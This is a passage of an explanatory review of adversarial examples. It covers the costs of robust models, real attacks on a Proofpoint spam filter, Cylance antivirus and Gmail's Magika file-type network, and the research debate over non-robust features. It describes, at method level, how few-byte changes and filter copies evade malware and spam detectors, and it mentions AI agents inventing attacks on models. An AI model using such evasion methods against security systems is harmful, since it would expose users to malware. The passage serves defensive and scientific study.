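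The result depends heavily on how much each kind of error costs. In Raff and colleagues' example of a wrongly approved loan, an ordinary borrower may repay it or be taken to court, but a fraudster may move the money abroad. If an error under attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, then by the same equation the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points of accuracy and still be worth using. At 100 times the cost, it can lose almost 48. Real robust models do worse than the equation assumes. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost about eight points of clean accuracy and still failed on 54% of attacked pictures. If 1% of inputs were attacks, using it would be worthwhile only if an error under attack cost at least 17 times as much as an ordinary error.

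Raff and colleagues then reviewed eight supposed real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They left out attacks carried out entirely by people, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages, so the list can't show how common simple methods are. The clearest crime was a $77 million fraud in China, in which thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check and issue false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints or in-person registration would have protected better than a more robust face-recognition model. Several of the other cases were academic demonstrations or flaws that outsiders reported to the companies involved.

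Two cases involved evading commercial security products. In one, researchers used information that a Proofpoint spam filter left in emails to train a copy of the filter, then used the copy to create messages that the original also misclassified. Raff and colleagues considered the risk low because the product had other layers that the attack did not affect. In the other, researchers took apart Cylance's antivirus software, found text that made its model treat a file as harmless, and added that text to malicious files. Spammers had used the same trick by adding innocent words to their messages. Raff and colleagues thought a robust model was one of the few workable remedies in this case, because the company has to give its software to home users, any of whom can examine it.

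They also recommend robust models for a few other groups, including governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. In other cases they prefer cheaper measures, such as requiring users to register, retraining the model regularly and checking a random sample of its decisions. They used judgement to estimate how likely each attack is, so a company with better data could reach a different answer.

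### An attack on Gmail's malware scanner

The strongest evidence that gradient attacks can matter in practice comes from inside Google. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail checks attachments. Running every specialized scanner on every file would be too slow, so Gmail first does a quick check for known malware, then uses a neural network called Magika to help identify the file's type and send it to the right scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that doesn't check for malicious PDFs.

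Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same weights, so Gmail's version was one of the rare systems open to a white-box attack. The researchers adapted a method for attacking language models. It uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect the network's answer, tries many replacements, keeps the best and repeats. When they ignored whether a file still worked, changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of files. When they changed only bytes that could be altered without damaging the file, they needed 13 to reach 90% across seven common formats. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, so 13 bytes are a little under 1% of its input.

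With permission from the Gmail team, researchers sent one altered malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. This single demonstration required further changes to get around other checks, and those changes might have made a real recipient less likely to open the file.

Counting altered bytes is a useful way to compare defences, but a real attacker can change as many as they like, as long as the file still works.

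Google's first option was to keep the production model secret and publish a different one. Retraining from a new random start cut the success rate of ten-byte attacks from 90% to 35%, but attackers could recover most of that drop by training several substitute models and fooling all of them at once. Adversarial training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model was trained to resist still succeeded almost every time.

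The defence that Google adopted scrambles each file's bytes with one round of AES, a standard cipher, using a secret key, before the network reads them. The network learns to classify scrambled files, and an attacker without the key doesn't know what input the network will receive. In tests, an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a millionth of a second per file.

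An attacker with the key could still fool the network, and one who could send enough queries might too. The defence hides the network's errors from outsiders but doesn't fix them, so scientists learn little from it about why a few bytes matter so much. Nasr and colleagues only wanted to stop the file-type model from being the easiest part of Gmail's defences to attack. A secret key also satisfies the field's testing rules, because Google can replace it easily.

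Nasr and colleagues accept that criminals rarely use gradients, usually because something else is easier. Gmail was an exception because fooling a small general-purpose network took less work than disguising malware from a specialized scanner. They do not report that any criminal used this attack. They expect more exceptions as companies build machine-learning models into products where people wouldn't think to look for them.

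### From "not observed" to "not a threat"

Apruzzese and colleagues' title claims more than their evidence supports. When they ask in their own slides whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)". Incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and chose to publish, and a company whose filter has failed has reasons to stay quiet. An email that gets past a filter also looks much the same whether its sender guessed or used an algorithm. Later papers tend to repeat the 2022 finding without a new search, as the 2026 paper on intrusion detection does. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there are "very few cases", which allows for some.

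The phishing sample was likely to miss the most successful attacks because it came from pages the detector was uncertain about. Biggio and Roli had pointed out that a capable attacker will try to make a model confidently wrong. A page that did this would get a low phishing score, pass as harmless and never reach the queue. The sample was also small. Even if the 100 pages had been chosen at random and the researchers could recognize a gradient attack on sight, finding none would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%.

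The evidence still supports the claim that simple methods are common and often sufficient. If most phishers used gradients, they would have little need for blurred logos. But the evidence describes the attackers of 2022, for whom expertise was expensive. In a Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common pattern, rather than computing an adversarial example.

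AI agents can increasingly do that kind of engineering. By 2025 they could already break some published image defences without help, and one has since invented new attacks on language models. This will not necessarily make gradient attacks more common, because agents can also produce ordinary phishing pages in greater numbers. Criminals will switch only if gradient attacks take little effort compared with the alternatives. Raff and colleagues expect this switch to happen eventually at companies that improve only their standard security, because the model will then be the easiest target left. They therefore advise even companies that don't need robust models now to include them in their long-term plans.

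Security engineers often fix a weakness before anyone has exploited it, and Google did so with Magika. The fix took almost no time and reduced accuracy only slightly. Adversarial training would have made Magika misidentify many more ordinary files. The lack of observed attacks is a good reason to reject defences with such large drawbacks for now, but not those with only minor ones.

The scientific reason for studying adversarial examples doesn't depend on whether real attackers use them. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models, but they say the research would be important even if no real attack ever took place, because it is about what machine-learning methods learn and why.

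## The experiment that trained networks on imperceptible patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations alter real patterns in the data, which people can't see but which help a network classify ordinary pictures correctly. Most earlier explanations had blamed a defect in the network, such as overfitting or excessive linearity. To test their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people.

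### Nine hundred weak clues

The idea grew out of a small mathematical model that four of the six researchers had helped to publish a year earlier. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, imagined a classifier that has to guess a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It sees one strong clue and *d* weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

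Suppose *p* = 0.95, *d* = 900 and η = 0.1. Each weak clue is then drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, so its sign matches the label 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 weak clues leaves the centres at 0.1 and −0.1 but cuts the standard deviation to 1/√900, or about 0.033. Each centre is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong clue.

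Suppose an attacker may change every clue by up to 0.2. Shifting each weak clue by 0.2 against the label moves its centre from 0.1 to −0.1, so the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong clue falls from 1 to 0.8 at worst, so it keeps its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong clue therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

The arithmetic resembles Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's linear account, in which many small effects add up. Tsipras and colleagues added that the classifier uses the vulnerable inputs because together they predict the label better than anything else does.

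Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this model, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most *p*δ/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, and at most 76% for one with 96%.

The 19% comes from the 5% of cases in which the strong clue is wrong. A classifier that is wrong only 1% of the time must go against the strong clue in at least four-fifths of them. An attacker can take a case where the strong clue is right and shift the weak clues so that it looks exactly like one of these exceptions. The classifier will then go against the correct clue at least four times in five, so it will be right in at most a fifth of the other 95% of cases, which is 19% of the total.

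More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself. The model may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, since any classifier trained to be accurate on this distribution will use the weak clues, and the same shift will fool all of them.

Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they built the conflict into the model by assuming that no classifier could be both robust and very accurate. People seem to be a counterexample for real pictures. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people sometimes score lower than networks on standard image tests, perhaps because networks use fragile clues that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may still rely on such clues for their accuracy.

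They checked the idea on real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it used only the more predictive pixels.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues turned the two kinds of clue into general definitions. A feature is any function *f* that converts an input into a number, such as a score for how furry a picture looks. They rescale each feature so that its mean over the data is zero and its variance is one. For two classes labelled +1 and −1:

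- A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, meaning that for some ρ > 0, $\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$.
- A useful feature is *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each input, meaning that for some γ > 0, $\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$.
- A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition, but an attacker can push its correlation with the label below zero.

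In the example above, the strong clue's correlation with the label is 0.9 and falls to 0.7 under attack. The rescaled average of the weak clues has a correlation of about 0.95, which the attack reverses to −0.95. Ordinary training rewards only correlation without an attack, so it favours the average. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on anything an attacker can reverse.

People choose the set of permitted changes, Δ, and a feature that is robust under one choice may not be robust under another.

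Nobody can list the features that a deep network uses, so the team couldn't sort them by hand. Instead, they used trained networks to edit the training pictures. In each experiment below, they trained a new network in the ordinary way on an altered training set, then tested it on unaltered test pictures.

### Removing the fragile patterns

The first altered set was meant to contain only robust features. Ilyas and colleagues built it from CIFAR-10 as follows:

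1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture, a change of that size moves each value by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps.
2. Take a training picture, such as a frog, and record the outputs of the robust network's second-to-last layer. The network's final decision is a linear function of these outputs, so they count as its features.
3. Pick another training picture at random and adjust its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the robust network's features match those of the frog.
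4. Label the result "frog" and repeat for every training picture.

If the adjustments don't disturb the patterns that the robust network ignores, those patterns should still come from the randomly chosen picture and so carry no information about the label. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network.

| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
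|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, "robustified" pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified pictures, without any attacks, produced a fairly robust network. The control network had none of this robustness, so the editing procedure alone can't explain it. Masked gradients are also an unlikely explanation, because attacks of up to 2,500 steps and a different attack objective lowered accuracy by no more than two points. The team got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to edit the pictures, so the pictures didn't simply encode the first network's weights.

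This rules out the idea that ordinary training, or some standard component of modern networks, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data they are trained on. The method needs a robust network to begin with and produces a much less robust one, so it isn't a shortcut to a secure model.

The experiment doesn't show whether the removed patterns were useful for classification. Removing them would also have helped if they were meaningless patterns that networks happened to rely on.

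### Learning from labels that look wrong

To find out whether fragile patterns are predictive, Ilyas and colleagues reversed the procedure so that only these patterns helped predict the label. They took a training picture, such as a dog, and chose a target class at random, say "cat". They then used 100 steps of PGD, within the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make an ordinary network classify the picture as a cat. They added the altered picture to a new training set with the label "cat". They describe such a picture as having the robust features of a dog and the non-robust features of a cat.

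A person would say that about nine in ten labels in this set are wrong, and the wrong ones follow no pattern. A new network trained on the set still classified 63.3% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. For example, it recognized real cats after training on pictures labelled "cat" that mostly showed something else.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains the result by contrasting two possible worlds. In the first, a network is sensitive to some direction that has nothing to do with the classes, perhaps because it overfitted. An attacker can exploit that direction, but a second network trained on the resulting adversarial examples will learn a meaningless rule and do badly on ordinary pictures. In the second world, the attack changes patterns that do distinguish the classes, so the second network can learn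 and use them. The 63.3% accuracy is possible only if the second world is at least part of the truth.

But when the new labels are random, the perturbation might also make a robust feature slightly predictive of them. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of one that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by only 0.1. The feature starts out uncorrelated with the random labels, but after the attacker nudges every picture towards its new label, the correlation is 0.1. A network could learn the right rule from that weak correlation.

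The third training set closes this loophole by giving every picture the label of the next class in the list, so all the dogs are labelled "frog" and all the frogs "horse". PGD then perturbs each picture to match its new label. Robust features now predict the training labels very well, but the associations are wrong for real pictures. In the two-class example, a cat labelled "dog" still has a feature value of at least 0.9, which strongly associates that feature with the wrong label. A network that learns from robust features will therefore classify a real dog as a frog.

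The network trained on this set got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right. It gave the shifted label, the one that robust features would suggest, to only 16.2%. The team then built a second set the same way, but with an adversarially trained network, in which PGD could not exploit non-robust features in the same way. A network trained on the second set gave the correct label to 5.8% of test pictures and the shifted label to 65.5%.

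The team repeated both experiments on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

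The ImageNet figures need careful interpretation because 118 of the 203 original classes in this collection are dog breeds, so a network that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. But neither altered training set favors that answer, because the random labels make all nine classes about equally common and the shifted labels never assign "dog" to a dog image.

The CIFAR-10 results also held up on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected. Networks trained on random labels scored 55% on it and those trained on shifted labels scored 44%, so they had not merely adapted to the original test images.

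The experiments show that a network can achieve much better than chance accuracy by learning only fragile patterns, and that it can rely on them more than on robust features even when both fit the training labels. The scores don't measure how much an ordinary network relies on fragile patterns, because PGD made those patterns strongly predictive of the assigned label in every training picture, and they may be fainter in natural pictures.

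### Why networks share their errors

If non-robust features are properties of the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, so a perturbation that reverses them for one network should also fool another. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial digits could fool a network trained on different data.

Some network designs may be better than others at learning the fragile patterns that a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, uses. Ilyas and colleagues also tested this prediction, by training five architectures on the shifted-label set they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that then scored higher on ordinary test pictures were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. This held even when the team counted only cases in which the fooled network gave the attacker's intended label.

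Five architectures are a small sample, and some other property could make a network both better at learning and easier to attack. But the theory predicted this relationship, and an explanation based on the quirks of individual networks would not have.

### A mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a case simple enough for exact analysis. Two classes have equal probability, and each is a cloud of points from a multidimensional bell curve:

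$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*,\, \Sigma_*)$$

The clouds have opposite centres and the same covariance Σ\*, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. A classifier that has learned the centres and the covariance predicts the sign of $x^\top\Sigma_*^{-1}\mu_*$. It therefore measures Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as large if the data rarely vary that much in that direction. The attacker's budget uses ordinary ℓ2 distance, which treats all directions alike.

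Suppose the data have two coordinates. The first has class centres at ±2 and a standard deviation of 1. The second has centres at ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In both, the centres are two standard deviations from zero, so each coordinate alone gives 97.7% accuracy. The best classifier combines them with weights of 2 and 20, which raises accuracy to 99.8%.

For a typical member of the positive class, the weighted score is 2 × 2 + 20 × 0.2 = 8. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can lower this by about 10, almost entirely by changing the second coordinate, which reduces accuracy to 23%. A change of 0.5 is small compared with the four units between the class centres, but it is five standard deviations in the second coordinate, which is a useful, non-robust feature.

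Ilyas and colleagues proved that vulnerability in this setting comes from the mismatch between the data's distance and the attacker's. If the total variance is fixed, the loss that an attacker can add is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction, because the two distances then agree up to scale. The proof covers an attacker who is penalized for larger changes instead of being held to a strict limit.

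They also worked out what adversarial training does in a close approximation of the problem. For small enough budgets, the classifier still learns the true centres, but it replaces the true covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which represents equal spread in all directions, and 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. With no attacker, 1/λ is zero and the formula gives the true covariance. With 1/λ = 0.1, the classifier in the example uses a variance of 1.19 instead of 1 for the first coordinate, and 0.137 instead of 0.01 for the second. The weights become about 1.7 and 1.5. Clean accuracy drops from 99.8% to 98.5%, but accuracy under the same attack rises from 23% to 93%.

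Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier act as if the fragile coordinate were much noisier than it is in the data, because people decided that a change of 0.5 should not matter.

The model may also explain why robust networks are easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues had mapped which pixels most affect a network's loss. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for robust ones. In the two-coordinate example, the direction that most changes the ordinary classifier's score is about 79 degrees from the line joining the two class centres. Robust training reduces this angle to about 35 degrees.

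### The accuracy that robustness costs

If non-robust features are useful, a network that stops using them should become less accurate on ordinary pictures, as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did. But Tsipras and colleagues found that with very little training data, adversarial training could improve accuracy on ordinary pictures, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added data, and eventually the robust networks became less accurate than normally trained ones.

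Recent measurements show the same loss of accuracy. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, while versions trained against ℓ2 budgets of 0.5, 1 and 3 scored 73.2%, 70.4% and 62.8%. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found losses of 2 to 12 points on five medical tasks. For images of tissue samples, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, but on deliberately degraded versions of those images, the robust network scored 45.8% and the ordinary one 24.9%. The better network for a hospital therefore depends on the images it will be used on.

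A feature that is useful on average can still mislead a network on some pictures. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with the robust one trained against a budget of 1. Of the 50,000 pictures, the ordinary network was right and the robust one wrong on 5,002, and the reverse was true on 2,140. When the researchers filtered the finest detail out of those 2,140 pictures, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. They conclude that fragile patterns had led it to the wrong class.

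Part of that recovery may be a selection effect. The ordinary network had failed on all 2,140 pictures, so almost any change could only help. Trimming 2% from the edges removed about a third of the pictures from this group, but others replaced them, so the group stayed nearly the same size.

Robust training doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a data set on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier instead, because nothing in the training favors the robust one. Robust training finds the robust classifier with no loss of accuracy. For real pictures, nobody knows how much of the loss is unavoidable.

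### From defects to human preferences

Ilyas and colleagues' results suggest that better training methods won't be enough to remove adversarial examples, because the perturbations exploit patterns that remain predictive on new pictures. If adversarial examples came only from overfitting or similar faults, better training would gradually remove them. But a network that gets better at finding predictive patterns may also find more of the fragile ones.

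A dog's ears matter no more to a network than an equally predictive texture that people can't see. Ilyas told *Wired* that these imperceptible features are special only because "we as humans are not sensitive to them", a remark repeated in MIT News' *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?* The team therefore called adversarial examples a human phenomenon. Someone who wants a network to ignore imperceptible patterns has to build that preference into its training.

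For Ilyas and colleagues, the perturbation budget also expresses a human judgement about which pictures should count as the same. Gilmer and colleagues' objection to ℓp limits has little force here, because Ilyas's team used PGD as an experimental tool for editing pictures. The most important accuracy figures come from test pictures that nobody had attacked.

The result also matters for explaining a network's decisions. Some methods adjust an explanation until it highlights parts of the picture that people recognize. If the network relied on invisible patterns, the adjusted explanation leaves out part of the reason for its decision. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that an explanation can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people unless training changes what the network relies on. Mouton and colleagues raise the same problem for doctors, who may have to decide whether to trust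 a diagnosis based on patterns they can't see.

Two members of the team, Ilyas and Engstrom, had earlier worked on the 3D-printed turtle. In the 2019 experiments, the team tried to find out why such attacks work, and the results could have counted against its theory. If the networks trained on mislabelled pictures had scored no better than chance, the team would have had no evidence that the perturbations carried anything useful.

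Press coverage sometimes overstated the results. MIT News reported that classifiers could identify a cat "just as easily" from non-robust features as from robust ones. On CIFAR-10, however, the networks trained on perturbed pictures reached 63.3% and 43.7% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for the network trained on the robustified set.

### What the researchers did not claim

Adversarial examples may also arise from causes other than useful features, according to a footnote in the paper, although its title suggests that they are never bugs. The footnote cites Preetum Nakkiran, who had built adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful. *Discussion and Author Responses* states that the team did not mean to rule out bugs. They claim that fixing every bug would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also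 notes that the theory does not cover adversarial examples that do not directly use such features.

The team also did not claim that the data alone makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. A data set may contain fragile, predictive patterns that only some architectures can learn. The robustified set shows that changing the data can be enough to make a network more robust, but architecture and training may also play a part.

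The formal definitions are also looser than the idea behind them. Suppose someone adds a robust, predictive feature to a fragile one unrelated to the label. The sum still correlates with the label, and an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the fragile part. The sum therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though only its robust part is useful.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the features in their experiment were not of this kind. If they had been, PGD would have reversed only the useless part of such a sum in the shifted-label set. The predictive part would still have been paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned it would have failed on the ordinary test pictures. Ilyas and colleagues left a more exact definition to later work.

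## The dispute over whether the imperceptible patterns are real features

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several comments on Ilyas and colleagues' paper, with the team's replies. The commenters accepted that networks could learn to recognize real pictures from training sets whose labels looked wrong, but they disagreed about what those networks had learned. More recently, some researchers have argued that adversarial examples are a side effect of how networks compress the information they store.

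### Robust signals in the random-label set

Ilyas and colleagues' highest accuracy figures came from training sets in which PGD had nudged each picture towards a randomly chosen class, which became its label. Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) tested whether those nudges also carried robust signals. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Because the features are linear, a short calculation is enough to prove that they withstand small ℓ2 changes. A new linear classifier, trained on the random-label set with only these ten features as input, classified 23.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Without any robust signal in the nudges, it should have scored about 10%.

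Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so robust signals may explain more than a third of the accuracy rather than about a quarter. That share is a minimum, because a deep robust network might supply better features than a linear one.

On the shifted-label set, where robust features point to the wrong class, the same test gave 6.81% accuracy, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the 43.7% accuracy there. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the risk of such leakage was one of their main reasons for making the shifted-label set.

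Some later researchers have not used the better-controlled version. Mouton and colleagues gave their perturbed medical images random labels. A network trained on them reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on a pneumonia task, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers assume that only the fragile patterns match the new labels, an assumption that failed in Goh's test, so their figures can't show how much of the accuracy comes from fragile patterns.

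Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the second network might be copying the first, a process called distillation. He found that networks can also learn from mislabelled pictures without any adversarial perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the second network can't be copying weights, because the effect persists when the two networks have different architectures. It could be copying features, they said, but that was their own hypothesis. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on this mistake learns the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs.

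### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, asked whether adversarial examples have to contain useful patterns at all. Ordinary PGD may pick some up along the way. When it pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane", for example, it may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran therefore looked for changes that fool one network, *f*, while ten others trained from different random starts keep giving the correct label *y*. The attack minimizes

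$$L(f, x', y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x', y)\right]$$

The first term encourages *f* to predict the wrong label, and the second encourages the other ten networks to predict the right one. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the method fooled *f* 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of Nakkiran's examples made a newly trained network give the intended wrong label, compared with 52.1% of the PGD examples. The new network was not one of the ten, so the failure to transfer was not limited to the networks used in the attack.

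Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of example. The table shows how the resulting networks labelled ordinary test pictures:

| Perturbations in the training set | Budget | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD | ℓ2, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, PGD | ℓ2, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
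| Nakkiran, non-transferring | ℓ2, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The networks trained on non-transferring examples learned from the visible content and attached the wrong names to it, as a person would have done.

The third row also weakens one of the original team's arguments. Engstrom and colleagues argue that their network would not have relied more on fragile patterns than on robust ones if PGD had added only a trace of useful pattern. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version, the network relied more on the robust patterns. That version used a different network, budget and number of attack steps, so which patterns a network relies on more seems to depend on such details. Still, 23.7% is far more than a network would score by relying on visible content alone.

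Nakkiran also built a data set in which networks become vulnerable although the data contain no fragile patterns. Each picture is all white or all black, with slightly noisy pixel values near +1 or −1, and has a 10% chance of a wrong label. A simple linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier, so the vulnerability arose later, as the network bent its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels.

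Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results, since they had not meant to rule out bugs. They thought the non-transferring examples supported their explanation of transfer, because other networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not fool them. Nakkiran agreed that standard PGD finds features. The exchange did not settle how common each kind of example is.

Nakkiran pointed out that moving every label in the original shifted-label set back by one class makes all the labels correct, but leaves each picture with an invisible pattern from another class. A network trained on this set should give real pictures a neighbouring class's name 43.7% of the time. Someone who could imperceptibly alter a training set could therefore ruin the classifier without mislabelling any pictures.

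### What counts as a feature

The commenters also questioned the formal definition of a non-robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for examples among linear features, which multiply the pixel values by a list of weights *a* and add up the results. After rescaling to a variance of one, such a feature's correlation with the label under the worst permitted change is

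$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

If a pattern's weights have length 1, an attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε can lower the pattern's correlation with the label by up to ε divided by the standard deviation of the data in the pattern's direction. Suppose a pattern has a correlation of 0.3 with the label and a standard deviation of 0.5. A budget of 0.25 can lower the correlation to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the pattern is useful but not robust.

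Goh applied this to frogs and trucks from CIFAR-10, checking the data's main directions of variation one at a time. Fine detail was more fragile than coarse structure but also less useful, and no single direction stood out as both useful and fragile. Goh got such a feature only by adding together many weak, fragile ones, much as Tsipras and colleagues' classifier had averaged 900 weak clues. Goh also pointed out that a mixture of a robust, predictive feature and a fragile, irrelevant one satisfies the definition.

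Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because every data set has non-robust features under it. A feature can be any function of the picture, so one could take a robust feature and reverse its sign only at points a tiny step away from each real picture, where no real picture lies. The new function predicts the label exactly as well as the old one, but an attacker can reverse its sign with a tiny change to the picture. It therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though it reflects no fragile pattern in the data.

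This is a good objection to the definition, but the experiment doesn't depend on one, because it tests only whether a network trained on the perturbations recognizes unaltered pictures. But the word "feature" remained vague enough for later researchers to mean different things by it.

### Learning without labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued for a stricter standard, under which a real feature should be useful for several ways of learning, not only when a network trains on labelled pictures. They tested three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which trains it to remove noise.

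After each kind of training, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal outputs. They scored it by dividing its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 under every method, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. If ordinary pictures gave 80% accuracy, a score of 0.307 would mean about 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

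The same thing happened in reverse when Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network. Those features gave 60.0% accuracy in contrastive learning but only 18.7% in training with labels. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and compared them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training pictures so that a network associates it with a class.

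The comparison goes too far, because a planted mark helps only with pictures that contain it, and Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on unaltered pictures. The low scores may also have a simpler cause. The pictures in the non-robust set keep their visible content, and training without labels does little to make a network record a pattern too faint to see. Once the labels are introduced, only the linear classifier can still learn from them. Li and colleagues do show that a pattern's usefulness depends on what a network is learning to do. Learning from the same data is therefore not enough to explain why networks share errors, since they must also be learning in a similar way.

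Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of some fragile patterns also depends on the rest of the picture. They took pictures that an ordinary network got wrong and a robust one got right, and transplanted their fine detail onto other pictures. The wrong label moved with the detail in only 0.17% of pairs. When they put the detail back on its own picture, the error returned 99.9% of the time. The receiving pictures were fairly easy, and the ordinary network classified most of them correctly even without fine detail, so the transplanted patterns had to outweigh strong evidence for the correct label. Still, the detail from these pictures did not produce the same label wherever it appeared.

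### Measuring the share of bugs

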